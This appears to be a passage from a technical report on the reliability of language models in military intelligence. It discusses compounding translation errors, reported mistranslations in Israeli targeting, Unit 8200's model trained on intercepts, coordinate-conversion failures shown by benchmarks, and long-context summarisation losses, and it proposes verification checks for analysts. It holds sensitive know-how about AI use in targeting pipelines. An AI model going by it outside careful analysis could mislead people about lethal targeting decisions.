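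Some of these models process the audio directly, without transcribing it first. In principle this preserves intonation, which can distinguish a question from an order. Among the downloadable systems, the best direct model scored 79% on Chinese dialects, against 74% for the best combination of a recogniser and a language model, but in the less-resourced languages the best combination led by 48% to 45%. Using a separate recogniser also leaves a transcript for a linguist to check. Khaled and colleagues said they built their own product this way partly so that each step could be checked.

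### How errors combine across stages

Suppose that transcription, translation and interpretation are each right for 90% of messages, and that they fail independently. The share of messages that come through all three correctly is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy at every stage while more than a quarter of the finished messages contained an error.

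In practice the stages share causes of failure, such as a bad line or an unfamiliar dialect. Suppose 20% of calls come over a bad line, where each stage is right 60% of the time, and the other 80% are clear, with each stage right 97.5% of the time. Each stage is still right 90% of the time on average. But the share of messages that come through correctly is now

0.2 × 0.6³ + 0.8 × 0.975³ ≈ 0.78

When errors at the three stages share causes, they tend to fall in the same messages, which raises the share of messages that come through correctly from 73% to 78%. That share would reach 90% if all three stages always failed on the same messages. In the 78% case, about 93% of the clear calls come through correctly, but only 22% of the bad ones do. If the most important callers use the worst lines, the average accuracy will badly mislead the analysts following them.

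A second translation system, like a second model used as a verifier, may share the first one's mistakes. Two systems that each mistranslate 10% of ambiguous phrases will both be wrong on 1% of them if their errors are independent, but on as many as 10% if their errors overlap.

### Translation errors in Israeli intelligence

Public evidence of translation errors in war comes largely from Israel. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the army used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and voice messages (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*). Company data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI's models after October 2023, but did not identify the models. OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model, Whisper, can invent text, including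 violent language, but the reporters did not link Whisper to any particular error in an intercept.

The fuller version of the Associated Press report describes one translation error. Arabic uses the same word for "payment" and for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. An officer said the software had chosen the wrong meaning and the person checking the translation had missed it at first. People discussing payments could have ended up on target lists. The officer, who said he was there by chance, caught the mistake. He also said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but the report gives no details of any resulting strike.

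The only source for this is an anonymous officer who did not name the software. His account is good evidence that a machine translation error can get past a human checker, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether a large language model was responsible.

The same officer said the system had misidentified students as potential militants. The only incriminating evidence attached to several people's profiles was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which contained at least 1,000 students' names from an exam list in Gaza. The error he described was one of interpretation, and nothing in his account suggests that the words were mistranslated.

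The investigation also covers an airstrike in Lebanon in November 2023 that killed three girls and their grandmother. A source with knowledge of the strike called it a mistake, but no one linked it to a translation. The army denied that AI systems were used during the strike itself and refused to say whether AI had helped select the target.

The report also includes opinions about risk. The officer worried that young soldiers under pressure to find targets quickly would jump to conclusions. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, said that relying too heavily on AI could harden people's existing biases.

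The Israeli army said that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target, and that its AI tools do not sacrifice accuracy for speed. It declined to answer detailed questions about commercial products. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. Microsoft declined to comment at the time, but confirmed in May 2025 that it supplied the defence ministry with AI services, including translation (Microsoft, 2025). It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

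Microsoft then reviewed a separate Guardian report that the army was storing intercepted calls on Azure. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of that report and had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. The decision concerned mass surveillance and did not address whether the translations were accurate.

### Unit 8200's model for spoken Arabic

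The Israeli army has tried to make up for the shortage of dialect text with its own intercepts. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that the army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was building a large language model from millions of intercepted conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the project existed. One source put the training text at 100 billion words of Arabic. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation says the model was meant to understand mainly Palestinian Arabic but also Lebanese dialects.

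Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a public lecture that existing models could process only standard Arabic. Today's leading products clearly handle some dialect, though his description may have been fair for the models his team tried. A source told +972 Magazine that the web has too few transcripts of phone calls and WhatsApp chats to train a model, so even trivial conversations were valuable as training data. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had deployed it. The investigation gives no error rate for the model, so the project is evidence that the army saw a gap in commercial models, but not that training on intercepts closed it. The 10% error rate in the article is for Lavender, a separate program for identifying suspected militants.

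Unit 8200 already used smaller language models to transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. According to the investigation, commanders who knew no Arabic could read this material and choose people to arrest without going through the unit's language centres. This bypassed the people most likely to notice a bad translation. Sources said the models had contributed to more arrests, though they considered the scale of the arrests a more pressing problem than the models' accuracy.

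Two outside experts warned about invented answers. Ori Goshen of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, some of whose employees worked on the project as reservists, said such models often produce answers that make no sense. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said the models' guesses could incriminate people. Neither described an error by Unit 8200's model.

The army told +972 Magazine that professionals lead a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible. It did not say how it prevents its models from worsening inaccuracies and biases, according to The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025). Google said its employees' work as reservists was unconnected to the company, and Meta and Microsoft declined to comment.

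### Checks for an intercept

Analysts should keep the original audio and link each translated sentence to the moment in the recording it came from. The Associated Press found that Israeli analysts had to take an extra step to hear the audio or see a translated transcript. A busy analyst is more likely to check a phrase if it takes one click. Analysts should also keep the original-language transcript, with the speaker's dialect forms intact, beside the translation.

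Software can catch some invented text by comparing the length of the transcript with the length of the recording. The speakers in "Bulbul" averaged between 1.1 and 1.9 words per second, depending on the country. People talk faster in conversation than when reading aloud, but if a ten-second clip produces a hundred words, someone should still check the transcript against the audio. This check will miss short invented phrases.

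A second speech recogniser and a second translation, preferably from a different developer, can show where the meaning is in doubt. Two systems may make the same error, so a linguist who is a native speaker of the dialect should check any phrase that could change the decision, such as a negative, name, time, weapon or order, even when the systems agree. The linguist should listen to the audio before reading the machine translation, so that the translation does not influence what they hear.

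If the linguist cannot settle the meaning of a word, the report should give both readings, even if the sentence is awkward: "He asked about the payment or the launcher grip." The next reader can then see that this word alone cannot justify putting the speaker on a target list.

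## Handling coordinates, distances and quantities

Analysts with an accurate translation of a report still have to turn its place names, times and figures into a point on a map. Errors here are easy to miss because a wrong coordinate looks like a right one. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic, but if a language model runs that software, the model still chooses which number and which place to enter.

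### Coordinate formats, datums and units

Latitude and longitude are written in three common formats. Decimal degrees use a single number, such as 27.1083 for a latitude. Degrees and decimal minutes divide each degree into 60 minutes, so the same latitude is 27°06.5′. The third format also divides each minute into 60 seconds, which gives 27°06′30″.

NATO ground forces mostly use the Military Grid Reference System (MGRS). It builds on Universal Transverse Mercator (UTM), a projection that divides most of the world into 60 strips and measures positions in metres. A point beside the Washington Monument has the MGRS reference 18S UJ 23371 06519. "18S" identifies a section of one strip and "UJ" a square within it, 100 kilometres on each side. The first half of the digits gives the distance east from the square's southwest corner (the easting), and the second half gives the distance north (the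 northing). Ten digits locate a point to 1 metre, eight (2337 0651) to 10 metres, and six (233 065) to 100 metres.

A coordinate also depends on a datum, the reference model of the earth's shape and position that the mapmaker used. GPS uses WGS 84. The same latitude and longitude on Japan's old Tokyo datum describe a point more than 400 metres away. Many reports omit the datum, so whoever converts the coordinate has to assume one.

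Times and units cause similar errors. A model that mistakes Iranian local time for Greenwich time will record a sighting three and a half hours too late, and a truck driving at 40 km/h covers 140 km in that time. NATO armies divide a circle into 6,400 mils and Russia's army into 6,000, so a bearing of 1,600 mils is due east in the NATO system and 6 degrees south of east in the Russian one. Many European documents write 12.5 tonnes as "12,5", and a model that drops the comma will report 125 tonnes.

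### What one misread coordinate does

Suppose a report gives a latitude of 27°06.5′ N. To convert it, divide the minutes by 60:

27 + 6.5/60 = 27.1083 degrees

A model might instead copy the digits across and write 27.065. The difference is 0.0433 degrees. One degree of latitude is about 111 km, so the point moves about 4.8 km south. Other misreadings cause smaller errors:

| Reading of 27°06.5′ | Decimal degrees | Error on the ground |
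|---|---|---|
| 6.5 minutes (correct) | 27.1083 | None |
| 6 minutes 50 seconds | 27.1139 | 0.6 km |
| 6 minutes 5 seconds | 27.1014 | 0.8 km |
| Digits copied after the decimal point | 27.0650 | 4.8 km |

Smaller errors may be more dangerous. A point that is 5 km off may fall in open country, where someone would question it, but a point that is 600 metres off could fall on another building in the same town.

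Swapping the easting and northing of a grid reference moves the point by

√2 × |easting − northing|

Swapping the two numbers moves the point in Washington 23.8 km to the northwest, because they differ by 16,852 metres. The swapped reference is still valid and lies in the same 100-kilometre square, so software that checks only the format would accept it.

A model can also add precision that the source never had. If a source gives 233 065 and a database field requires ten digits, the model may write 23300 06500. The original six digits only place the object within a 100-metre square. Ten digits indicate a position accurate to 1 metre, but these mark the corner of the square, which may be up to 141 metres from the object.

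### Why text prediction handles numbers badly

Models split numbers into tokens inconsistently. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives an example in which 12345 may be a single token while 12346 is split into "123" and "46". Two almost equal numbers can therefore be represented by quite different tokens.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 splits digits into groups of three from the left. Without spaces, the Washington reference's digits become 233, 710, 651 and 9, so the second token contains the end of the easting and the start of the northing. A space between easting and northing prevents this, though the researchers did not test grid references.

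Bie and colleagues at Google asked models to add pairs of whole numbers up to 100 digits long and reply with just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most errors were of two kinds. In one, the model shifted a number sideways before adding. In the other, it carried a one when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Together these explained 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Coordinates are much shorter than 100 digits, so a single addition will seldom go wrong, but converting them to a grid takes a long chain of steps, including trigonometry. Models can reduce such errors by writing out their working. However, *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models needed excessive amounts of it even for basic calculations.

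Models also fill in digits when they don't know them, and the prompt can encourage this. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (Mioduski, 2025) asked six OpenAI models to locate plots of land from descriptions about 300 years old. The prompt required seconds to five decimal places, a precision of less than a millimetre, but the models' average errors ranged from 23 to 50 km. *CURIE* (2025), a test of scientific reading, asks for the coordinates of the area shown on a map and tells the model to guess if it is unsure. That instruction is reasonable in a benchmark, but it would put made-up locations in an intelligence database.

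Asking a model for the same location several times may not reveal that its answers are wrong. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) compared repeated estimates of a location in Innsbruck, Austria. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers varied by only about 20 metres, but on average they were 316 metres north of the true point.

### Tests without tools

The broadest test, *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), gave 14 models 17 kinds of coordinate problem without a calculator or map. The table shows scores for five models. "Grid" means converting latitude and longitude to or from either UTM or the grid that web maps use. "Part-way point" means finding the point a given fraction of the way between two places.

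| Model | Degree formats | Grid | Distance | Bearing | Part-way point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.8% | 90.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 84.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6% | 20.7% | 97.6% | 84.5% | 2.6% |
| Mistral Large | 87.8% | 59.5% | 87.2% | 56.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1% | 3.8% | 68.2% | 45.1% | 0.8% |

The high scores for distance and bearing are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. Truong and colleagues accepted distances within 5 km or 5%, whichever was larger, and bearings within 5 degrees, which is almost 900 metres to one side at a range of 10 km. They also describe some scores as 100% minus the average percentage error, so a score of 99.9% does not necessarily mean that 999 in 1,000 answers were right.

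The scores for degree formats, by contrast, are too low, because most of GPT-4.1's errors on that task were harmless differences in decimal places, such as "30" instead of "30.0". In one of the few serious errors, GPT-4.1 converted the numbers exactly but swapped the letters N and E, which turned a point in southern Somalia into one in southern France.

Grid conversion is the closest of these tasks to military practice, because MGRS uses UTM's eastings and northings. When asked to convert the position of Ngong, Kenya, to UTM, GPT-4.1 gave an easting that was 25 km off and a northing with a digit missing. A simple range check would catch the northing, which would put the town in Antarctica, but would miss the easting because it is a plausible number.

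Newer models would probably do better, especially since Truong and colleagues turned reasoning off or down for most of the models they tested. But Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, almost never converted a grid position correctly.

The models' knowledge of places was much weaker than their arithmetic. Given a city's coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country about 97% of the time but the right city only 23% of the time, the best result of any model. Models tended to name a larger town nearby. For example, GPT-4.1 mistook Villanueva in Colombia for Maicao, 50 km away. On average, the models correctly named 14.7% of cities in North America, 5.0% in the Middle East and 2.6% in South Asia. The test gave no credit for naming an adjoining city.

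In the opposite task, finding coordinates for a named place, model size made a large difference. *GeoBenchLLM* (Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues, 2026) tested downloadable models on 87 such questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered 72% acceptably, its 20-billion-parameter version 48%, and Qwen3-8B 43% with reasoning turned on. The paper also tested whether models could work out the direction between two points from a chain of descriptions, for example when a gun is north of a mill that is east of a bridge. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on this from 23% to 53%, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 64%.

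### Shared place names and military maps

Truong and colleagues found 847 names in a public database that at least four places share. Models could nearly always pick the right one of four places when the question gave its coordinates, but a field report that names a village often gives no coordinates. Without them, models tend to assume the better-known place is meant, which is a problem in a war fought in small villages. When another question asked which of five towns was farthest from the rest, GPT-4.1 answered wrongly because it took Rye to be the English town instead of the one in Australia.

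Some errors of this kind come from databases and older software. Mioduski describes a conventional program that looked up "St. Paul's Parish", a colonial church district in central Virginia, and matched it to the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km away. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) tested systems that match names in text to a gazetteer, a list of places with their locations. The systems' average errors were large partly because duplicate names led to some matches on the wrong continent. Searching down through a hierarchy of areas, instead of searching all places at once, raised one system's accuracy from 26–47% to 64–84% across four datasets but lowered another's on two of them.

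Descriptions of distance are also ambiguous. Mioduski cites research in which GPT models interpreted "near" in much the same way whether the question concerned a neighbourhood or a continent. If a report describes a launcher as "near" a school, the model has little basis for choosing between 50 metres and 5 km, so it should quote the phrase instead of supplying a figure.

*Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which Park and colleagues cite in "SALUTE", tests map reading in a military setting. Two of the *Mil-SCORE* researchers work at the US Army's research laboratory. Military experts wrote questions about a training scenario with operation orders, spreadsheets and maps. Each model could list and read the files and load the maps, but got no hints about which to use. On 60 questions, GPT-4o got 58.3% right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 51.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 26.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5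 21.7%.

The ranking is weak evidence of which model reads maps best, because each model had only ten steps per question and the Claude and Gemini models often used them up describing what they intended to do. The researchers counted these cases as wrong. They also shrank the map images, which may have made small labels hard to read. A more useful finding is that GPT-4o got only 40% of the simplest questions right, but 75% of those that required several sources. According to Palnitkar and colleagues, models often answered the simple questions from general knowledge without opening the files. An officer should therefore check that a model has opened the map before trusting even a simple answer about it.

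Civilian map tests cover some of the same skills. *CartoMapQA* (Ung, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognise map features, use the scale and give directions. *FRIEDA* (2025) adds questions that require several maps and reports that models still have trouble combining legends, scales and compass directions. Military maps are unlikely to be easier, because they add unit symbols and boundaries drawn over the terrain.

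### What calculation and mapping software fixes

Giving a model a calculator removes most arithmetic errors. In the addition test, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could write and run short programs did far better than the same model without that ability. It still failed when it didn't use the program or miscopied the program's answer. Extra training is a poor substitute for a calculator. When Truong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on examples of their own tasks, its score for calculating areas rose from 0 to 25.9%, but its score for bearings fell from 90.5% to 78.2%.

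Looking up coordinates can also correct false assumptions. Portland, Oregon, is farther north than Toronto, but GPT-4.1 tended to place Toronto farther north because Canada is north of the United States. With the coordinates in the prompt, the model's accuracy on 22 questions about direction rose from 41% to 64%.

The benefit is less clear when the model has to decide what to look up. Mioduski gave two models access to Google's geocoder, a service that returns coordinates for a place name. GPT-4.1's average error rose from 28.5 km to 37.2 km. The smaller o4-mini's error fell from 41.6 km to 37.6 km, a change well within the uncertainty of a test with 43 plots. In one case, the unaided o3 model was 9 km off and GPT-4.1 with the geocoder was 1.5 km off. In others, the first search returned the wrong place and the model averaged that point with later results, which kept the error in its answer.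 Modern geocoders handle colonial place names poorly, and they may do just as poorly with the names that soldiers give to hills and roads.

Other evidence is more favourable to tools. Mioduski cites an earlier system in which a fine-tuned model identified the place a text referred to and then passed its full name to three geocoders. The combination was 7 to 17 percentage points more accurate than either part alone. But the test counted any answer within 161 km as correct, so it shows that the system usually found the right region but not whether it could find the right village.

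Longer tasks leave more room for error. *GISAgentBench* (2026) tested six AI agents on tasks that professional mapmakers perform, giving them 128 mapping functions to use. The best agent fully solved 32.7% of the tasks. Most failures came from leaving out steps or doing them in the wrong order, and few came from badly formed commands. For example, an agent might draw a 500-metre circle around a hospital before converting the map from degrees to metres. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) instead treats exact settings, such as distances, as the main factor in whether a task succeeds, but the researchers gave this as the reason for their scoring method. *GISAgentBench* is better evidence on why agents fail because it compared their output with known correct results.

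### Checks on a coordinate

The table shows which errors conversion software prevents.

| Error | Does conversion software prevent it? | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | Yes | Convert back |
| Digit dropped or transposed in copying | No | Compare with the source text |
| Minutes read as decimals | Only if the software receives the original text | Convert back to the source's format |
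| Easting and northing swapped | No | Plot the point |
| Wrong place with the same name | No | Compare with the description |
| Wrong datum, time zone or unit | No | Ask the sender |
| Digits the source never had | No | Count the digits |

The record should keep the coordinate exactly as it appears in the source, next to the converted value. A short program can find most coordinates by their pattern and pass them straight to the converter, so the model never retypes them. If the source doesn't include a datum or time zone, the record should note that, because a later reader will otherwise assume that someone checked. The converted value should be no more precise than the original.

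Converting a coordinate back to its original format reliably catches errors only if the result is compared with the source string. The wrong value in the worked example, 27.065, converts back to 27°03.9′, which differs from the source's 27°06.5′. But if the model first miscopies the latitude as 27°05.6′, the converter will return 27.0933, which converts back to 27°05.6′. Comparing that result with what the model entered, rather than with the source, would miss the error.

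Plotting the coordinates on a map exposes large errors, such as a tank in the sea or a Somali town in France. To catch smaller errors, a person should compare the plotted point with the report's description. If the report describes a crossroads south of a river and the point is in a field north of it, either the coordinates or the description is wrong. This comparison needs a current map or image, and it can still miss cases where the coordinates are correct but the description is outdated, as may have happened in the strike at Minab. When several places share a name, the analyst should see all the candidates near the reported area, and the distances between them, before accepting the model's choice.

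## Combining large sets of intelligence documents

After staff place a report on the map, they have to compare it with the others. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 96,000 English words, or nearly 400 reports of 250 words each. The largest commercial windows hold about a million tokens. But a report that fits in the window may still have no effect on the model's answer.

### Why a model overlooks a relevant report

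Before producing each token, a model scores the tokens already in its window for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Researchers call this attention. In a simplified case, one relevant token scores d points higher than each of n others, and its weight is

1 / (1 + n × e^(−d))

Extra text raises n, which lowers the weight. Similar text lowers it far more than unrelated text does, because its score is close to that of the relevant token. Eight similar tokens that score one point lower than the relevant token reduce the weight to about 25%. It would take about 65,000 unrelated tokens scoring ten points lower to do the same. A real model makes many such calculations and can learn to compensate, so the formula explains the tendency but does not predict an error rate.

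*UNREAL* (2026) tested a small model by keeping the passage with the answer in the input and adding others. Passages that a search had picked as similar to the question lowered the score more than the same number of random passages, and the gap grew as more were added. Intelligence reports contain many similar passages, since fifty patrols may describe trucks on the same road.

Joining facts that share no words is harder than finding a single sentence. Suppose an intercept reads "the cousins have moved into the sugar factory", and an older report notes that "the cousins" is a nickname for the 4th Brigade's signals company. A question about the 4th Brigade shares words with the older report but none with the intercept, which gives the company's new location.

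### Tests from 2023 to 2025

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Most models did best when the answer came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 88.3% of the questions right when it was given only the relevant passage and 56.1% when it was given none. When it was given 20 or 30 passages with the answer in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages.

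*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggested that the problem arises because training seldom teaches models that crucial information can appear anywhere in a long input. The pattern also varies. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured text near the end, but often recalled facts from the middle better than facts from the start. Putting the most important report first is therefore not a reliable remedy.

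Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, tested 17 models on 13 tasks, including following a chain of references and picking out the most common words. Nearly all the models could find a single planted sentence. But GPT-4's average over all the tasks fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 96.5% to 66.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only about two points. As inputs grew, several models relied more on what they had learned in training. For an intelligence user, that would mean answers based on old web text instead of the reports.

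*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed the words shared by the question and the text containing the answer, which make searching easy. In one example, a sentence planted in the text says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden, where the opera house stands. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

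Later in 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation became less reliable as inputs got longer, even on simple tasks such as copying repeated words. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) also found that input length by itself lowers performance.

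### Results for current models

Newer tests measure different abilities. In MRCR, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. OpenAI reports its own MRCR scores in *GPT-6 Astra*. *CorpusQA* (2026) asks questions whose answers depend on a whole collection of documents. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) hid a run of five words in alphabetical order in a list of about 26,000 random strings. *XL-DocBench* (2026) asks about extra-long documents, and *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) asks about professional PDFs of up to 873 pages.

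| Task | Input length | Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce one of eight similar replies | 512,000 to 1 million tokens | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 |
| The same | The same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 |
| Answer questions about a whole collection | 128,000 tokens | GPT-5 | 82.0 |
| The same | 128,000 tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 |
| The same | 1 million tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7 |
| Find five words in alphabetical order | 128,000 tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 |
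| The same, with eight near misses scattered around | 128,000 tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| Answer questions about extra-long documents | Up to about 800,000 tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.8 |
| Answer questions about professional PDFs | Up to 873 pages | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.5 |

The best models now have little trouble finding a described passage anywhere in a long input. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have solved one of the lasting problems with long inputs. But performance depends on the version. AnotherWrapper's *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m* (2026), a price-comparison page, lists scores on the longest inputs of 98.1% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 41.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Sol. An upgrade can also lower the score, which fell from 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32.2% for Opus 4.7, according to CodingFleet's blog post *Context Window Lie* (2026).

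There is less evidence of progress in joining facts. OpenAI's announcement gives no result for Astra on a test like NoLiMa. Models small enough to run on a laptop still do badly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000.

The fall from 97% to 1% overstates the danger of near misses. Jain and Velingker capped each answer, including its reasoning, at 16,000 tokens, and most failures came from reaching that limit. When the test used words from real documents, scattered near misses lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score only from 61% to 49%. When they placed the near misses next to the right answer instead, the score rose to 93%, and to 98% in the test with random strings. This suggests staff should group reports by place and event before giving them to a model, although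 nobody seems to have tested this on intelligence reports.

Systems still have trouble keeping track of a whole set of documents. On *XL-DocBench*, no system correctly answered more than 30.8% of the questions about coverage, or more than 36.4% of those about what one set contains and another lacks. An officer asks this kind of question when checking which companies have not reported since noon. On the professional PDFs, the systems' recurring errors included ignoring footnotes and exclusions and using superseded evidence. More than a third of those tasks depended mainly on images, so part of the low score reflects trouble reading diagrams.

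### One long input, retrieval or staged summaries

Staff can give the model all 400 reports at once, but its answer may still leave out caveats that the reports contain. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) found that when models summarised a set of news articles directly, an article's position affected how well the summary covered it. Coverage improved when a separate algorithm first chose a varied set of key points. In *ARC* (2025), a study of long legal opinions and other documents, summaries left out important facts more often than they misstated them. The briefs in MA-Bench showed the same pattern.

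Retrieval gives the model only the passages that a search selects. In *UNREAL*, a small model did better with selected passages than with the full text, regardless of how many passages it received. But a search for "4th Brigade" may miss the intercept about the cousins. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) concludes that such failures limit performance more than the model's reading does. Retrieval can also make a model less likely to abstain when it should. On *XL-DocBench* questions that the documents could not answer, one retrieval system using GPT-5.4 scored 22.0%, while several models that read the documents in one input scored above 78%. The retrieval system answered anyway because it had found partly relevant pages.

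In staged summarisation, software might divide 400 reports into 20 batches, have a model summarise each batch, then have it summarise the 20 summaries. This suits collections too large for any model's context window, but it can obscure minority reports. If six reports contradict the main account and fall into six different batches, each is outnumbered 19 to one in its batch, and the batch summaries may not show that there were six. Direct measurements of this loss are scarce. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem in its coding software, where a model can leave out details each time it condenses its earlier work. Its experimental alternative keeps running notes and leaves the original text searchable.

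| | Everything in one input | Retrieved passages | Summaries of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority reports | The answer may pass over them | The search may not return them | Any batch summary may drop them |
| Caveats | The answer may omit them | They may sit in a passage the search left behind | Each rewriting can weaken or drop them |
| Source reliability grades | The answer may weigh all sources alike | The grade may be in a header cut off from the passage | They vanish unless every stage copies them |
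| Dates | Old and new facts may mix | An old report may outrank a newer one | "Yesterday" loses its meaning |
| How to detect the loss | Shuffle the reports and compare the answers | Count how many known relevant reports the search returns | Trace a sample of original claims through each stage |

Copying the date, source and reliability grade into every passage prevents some of these losses. Ordinary software can do this before the text is given to a language model.

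### Double counting, lost doubts and false agreement

Suppose a drone operator in Iran reports four trucks at a mill at 06:10 Greenwich time, and a villager reports four lorries by the river at 9:40 a.m. local time. The two times are the same. If the mill stands by the river, the reports probably describe one convoy, but a model may count eight vehicles. The opposite error is to merge two convoys into one, which *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) calls conflation. No published study seems to measure how often models count one event twice, so a buyer would have to test for it with pairs of reports already known to describe either the same event or different ones.

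Double counting also makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the enemy plans a crossing, and a report of such a plan is four times as likely if the plan exists as if it does not. One report raises the chance to 50%, and a second, independent report raises it to 80%. If both reports repeat the same informant's claim, the chance should stay at 50%. Human analysts make this mistake too, but a model cannot avoid it if its input never identifies the original source.

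Another common fault is dropping words such as "unconfirmed". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones mostly survived. If the same holds for intelligence, "unconfirmed" in a written report is more likely to survive than "I think Thursday, maybe" in an intercept. NATO staff also grade a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. If a summary says only "a source reports", readers can't tell a B2 report from an E5 report.

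A report can look complete despite these losses. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 261 disaster reports that DeepSeek models wrote from social media posts with 121 professional reports by humanitarian organisations. Kumar scored each report on whether it covered 15 kinds of information. For Cyclone Idai, one grading model gave the best machine-written group 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, though three other graders rated the professional reports higher. But across three disasters, the machine-written reports contained only 5.4–11.0% of the official figures published the same day. In all 12 comparisons, they also gave details such as the report date and issuing organisation less often than the professional reports did.

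Much of this information was missing from the posts, so the models could not have supplied it. That makes the study less convincing as evidence that models discard facts than as evidence that a filled-in template proves little. A DeepSeek model helped to build the template by labelling the contents of professional reports, and none of the final 15 categories covers doubt about unconfirmed figures. Staff who use a model to draw up a checklist should therefore add caveats and reliability grades themselves.

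Contradictions between documents can also disappear in a summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites research in which summaries of conflicting studies drifted towards "spurious consensus", and proposes combining the individual claims in a separate step. A simpler remedy is to instruct the model, as *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) does, to give both versions of an important disputed fact and say who reported each, rather than adopt the most repeated one.

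Checking the finished report for contradictions can miss conflicts between its sources. *TVIR* (2026) defines a contradiction as statements in a report that cannot all be true and that the report does not reconcile. A summary that included only one version of events, with no mention of the others, would pass this test.

### The chance of missing a contrary report

Suppose 394 reports support the view that the 4th Brigade will cross on Thursday, and six contradict it. The model notices each contrary report 95% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that it notices all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so it misses at least one in about

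1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

of runs. To bring this below 5%, the model would have to notice each report at least 99.1% of the time.

Staged summaries make the problem worse. If six contrary reports go through three stages, and each report has a 95% chance of being kept at each stage, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

Missing one report matters more when the others don't contain the same information. If all six say the brigade's bridging equipment is elsewhere, the model can miss one and still have reason to doubt the crossing. If only one mentions the equipment, missing it removes the main reason for doubt. Misses may also share a cause. If all six reports use a local name for the river, the model could miss all of them, which would almost never happen if the misses were independent.

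### Checks on a combined report

Staff can measure how often the model notices a contrary report by adding invented ones to a copy of the real collection, asking the usual question, and counting how many appear in the answer. The copy must stay separate so that no invented report enters a real product. The test reports should look like real ones and sit at different positions in the collection, and some should share no words with the question. The model would have to catch about 59 in a row, spread across many separate runs, for staff to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%.

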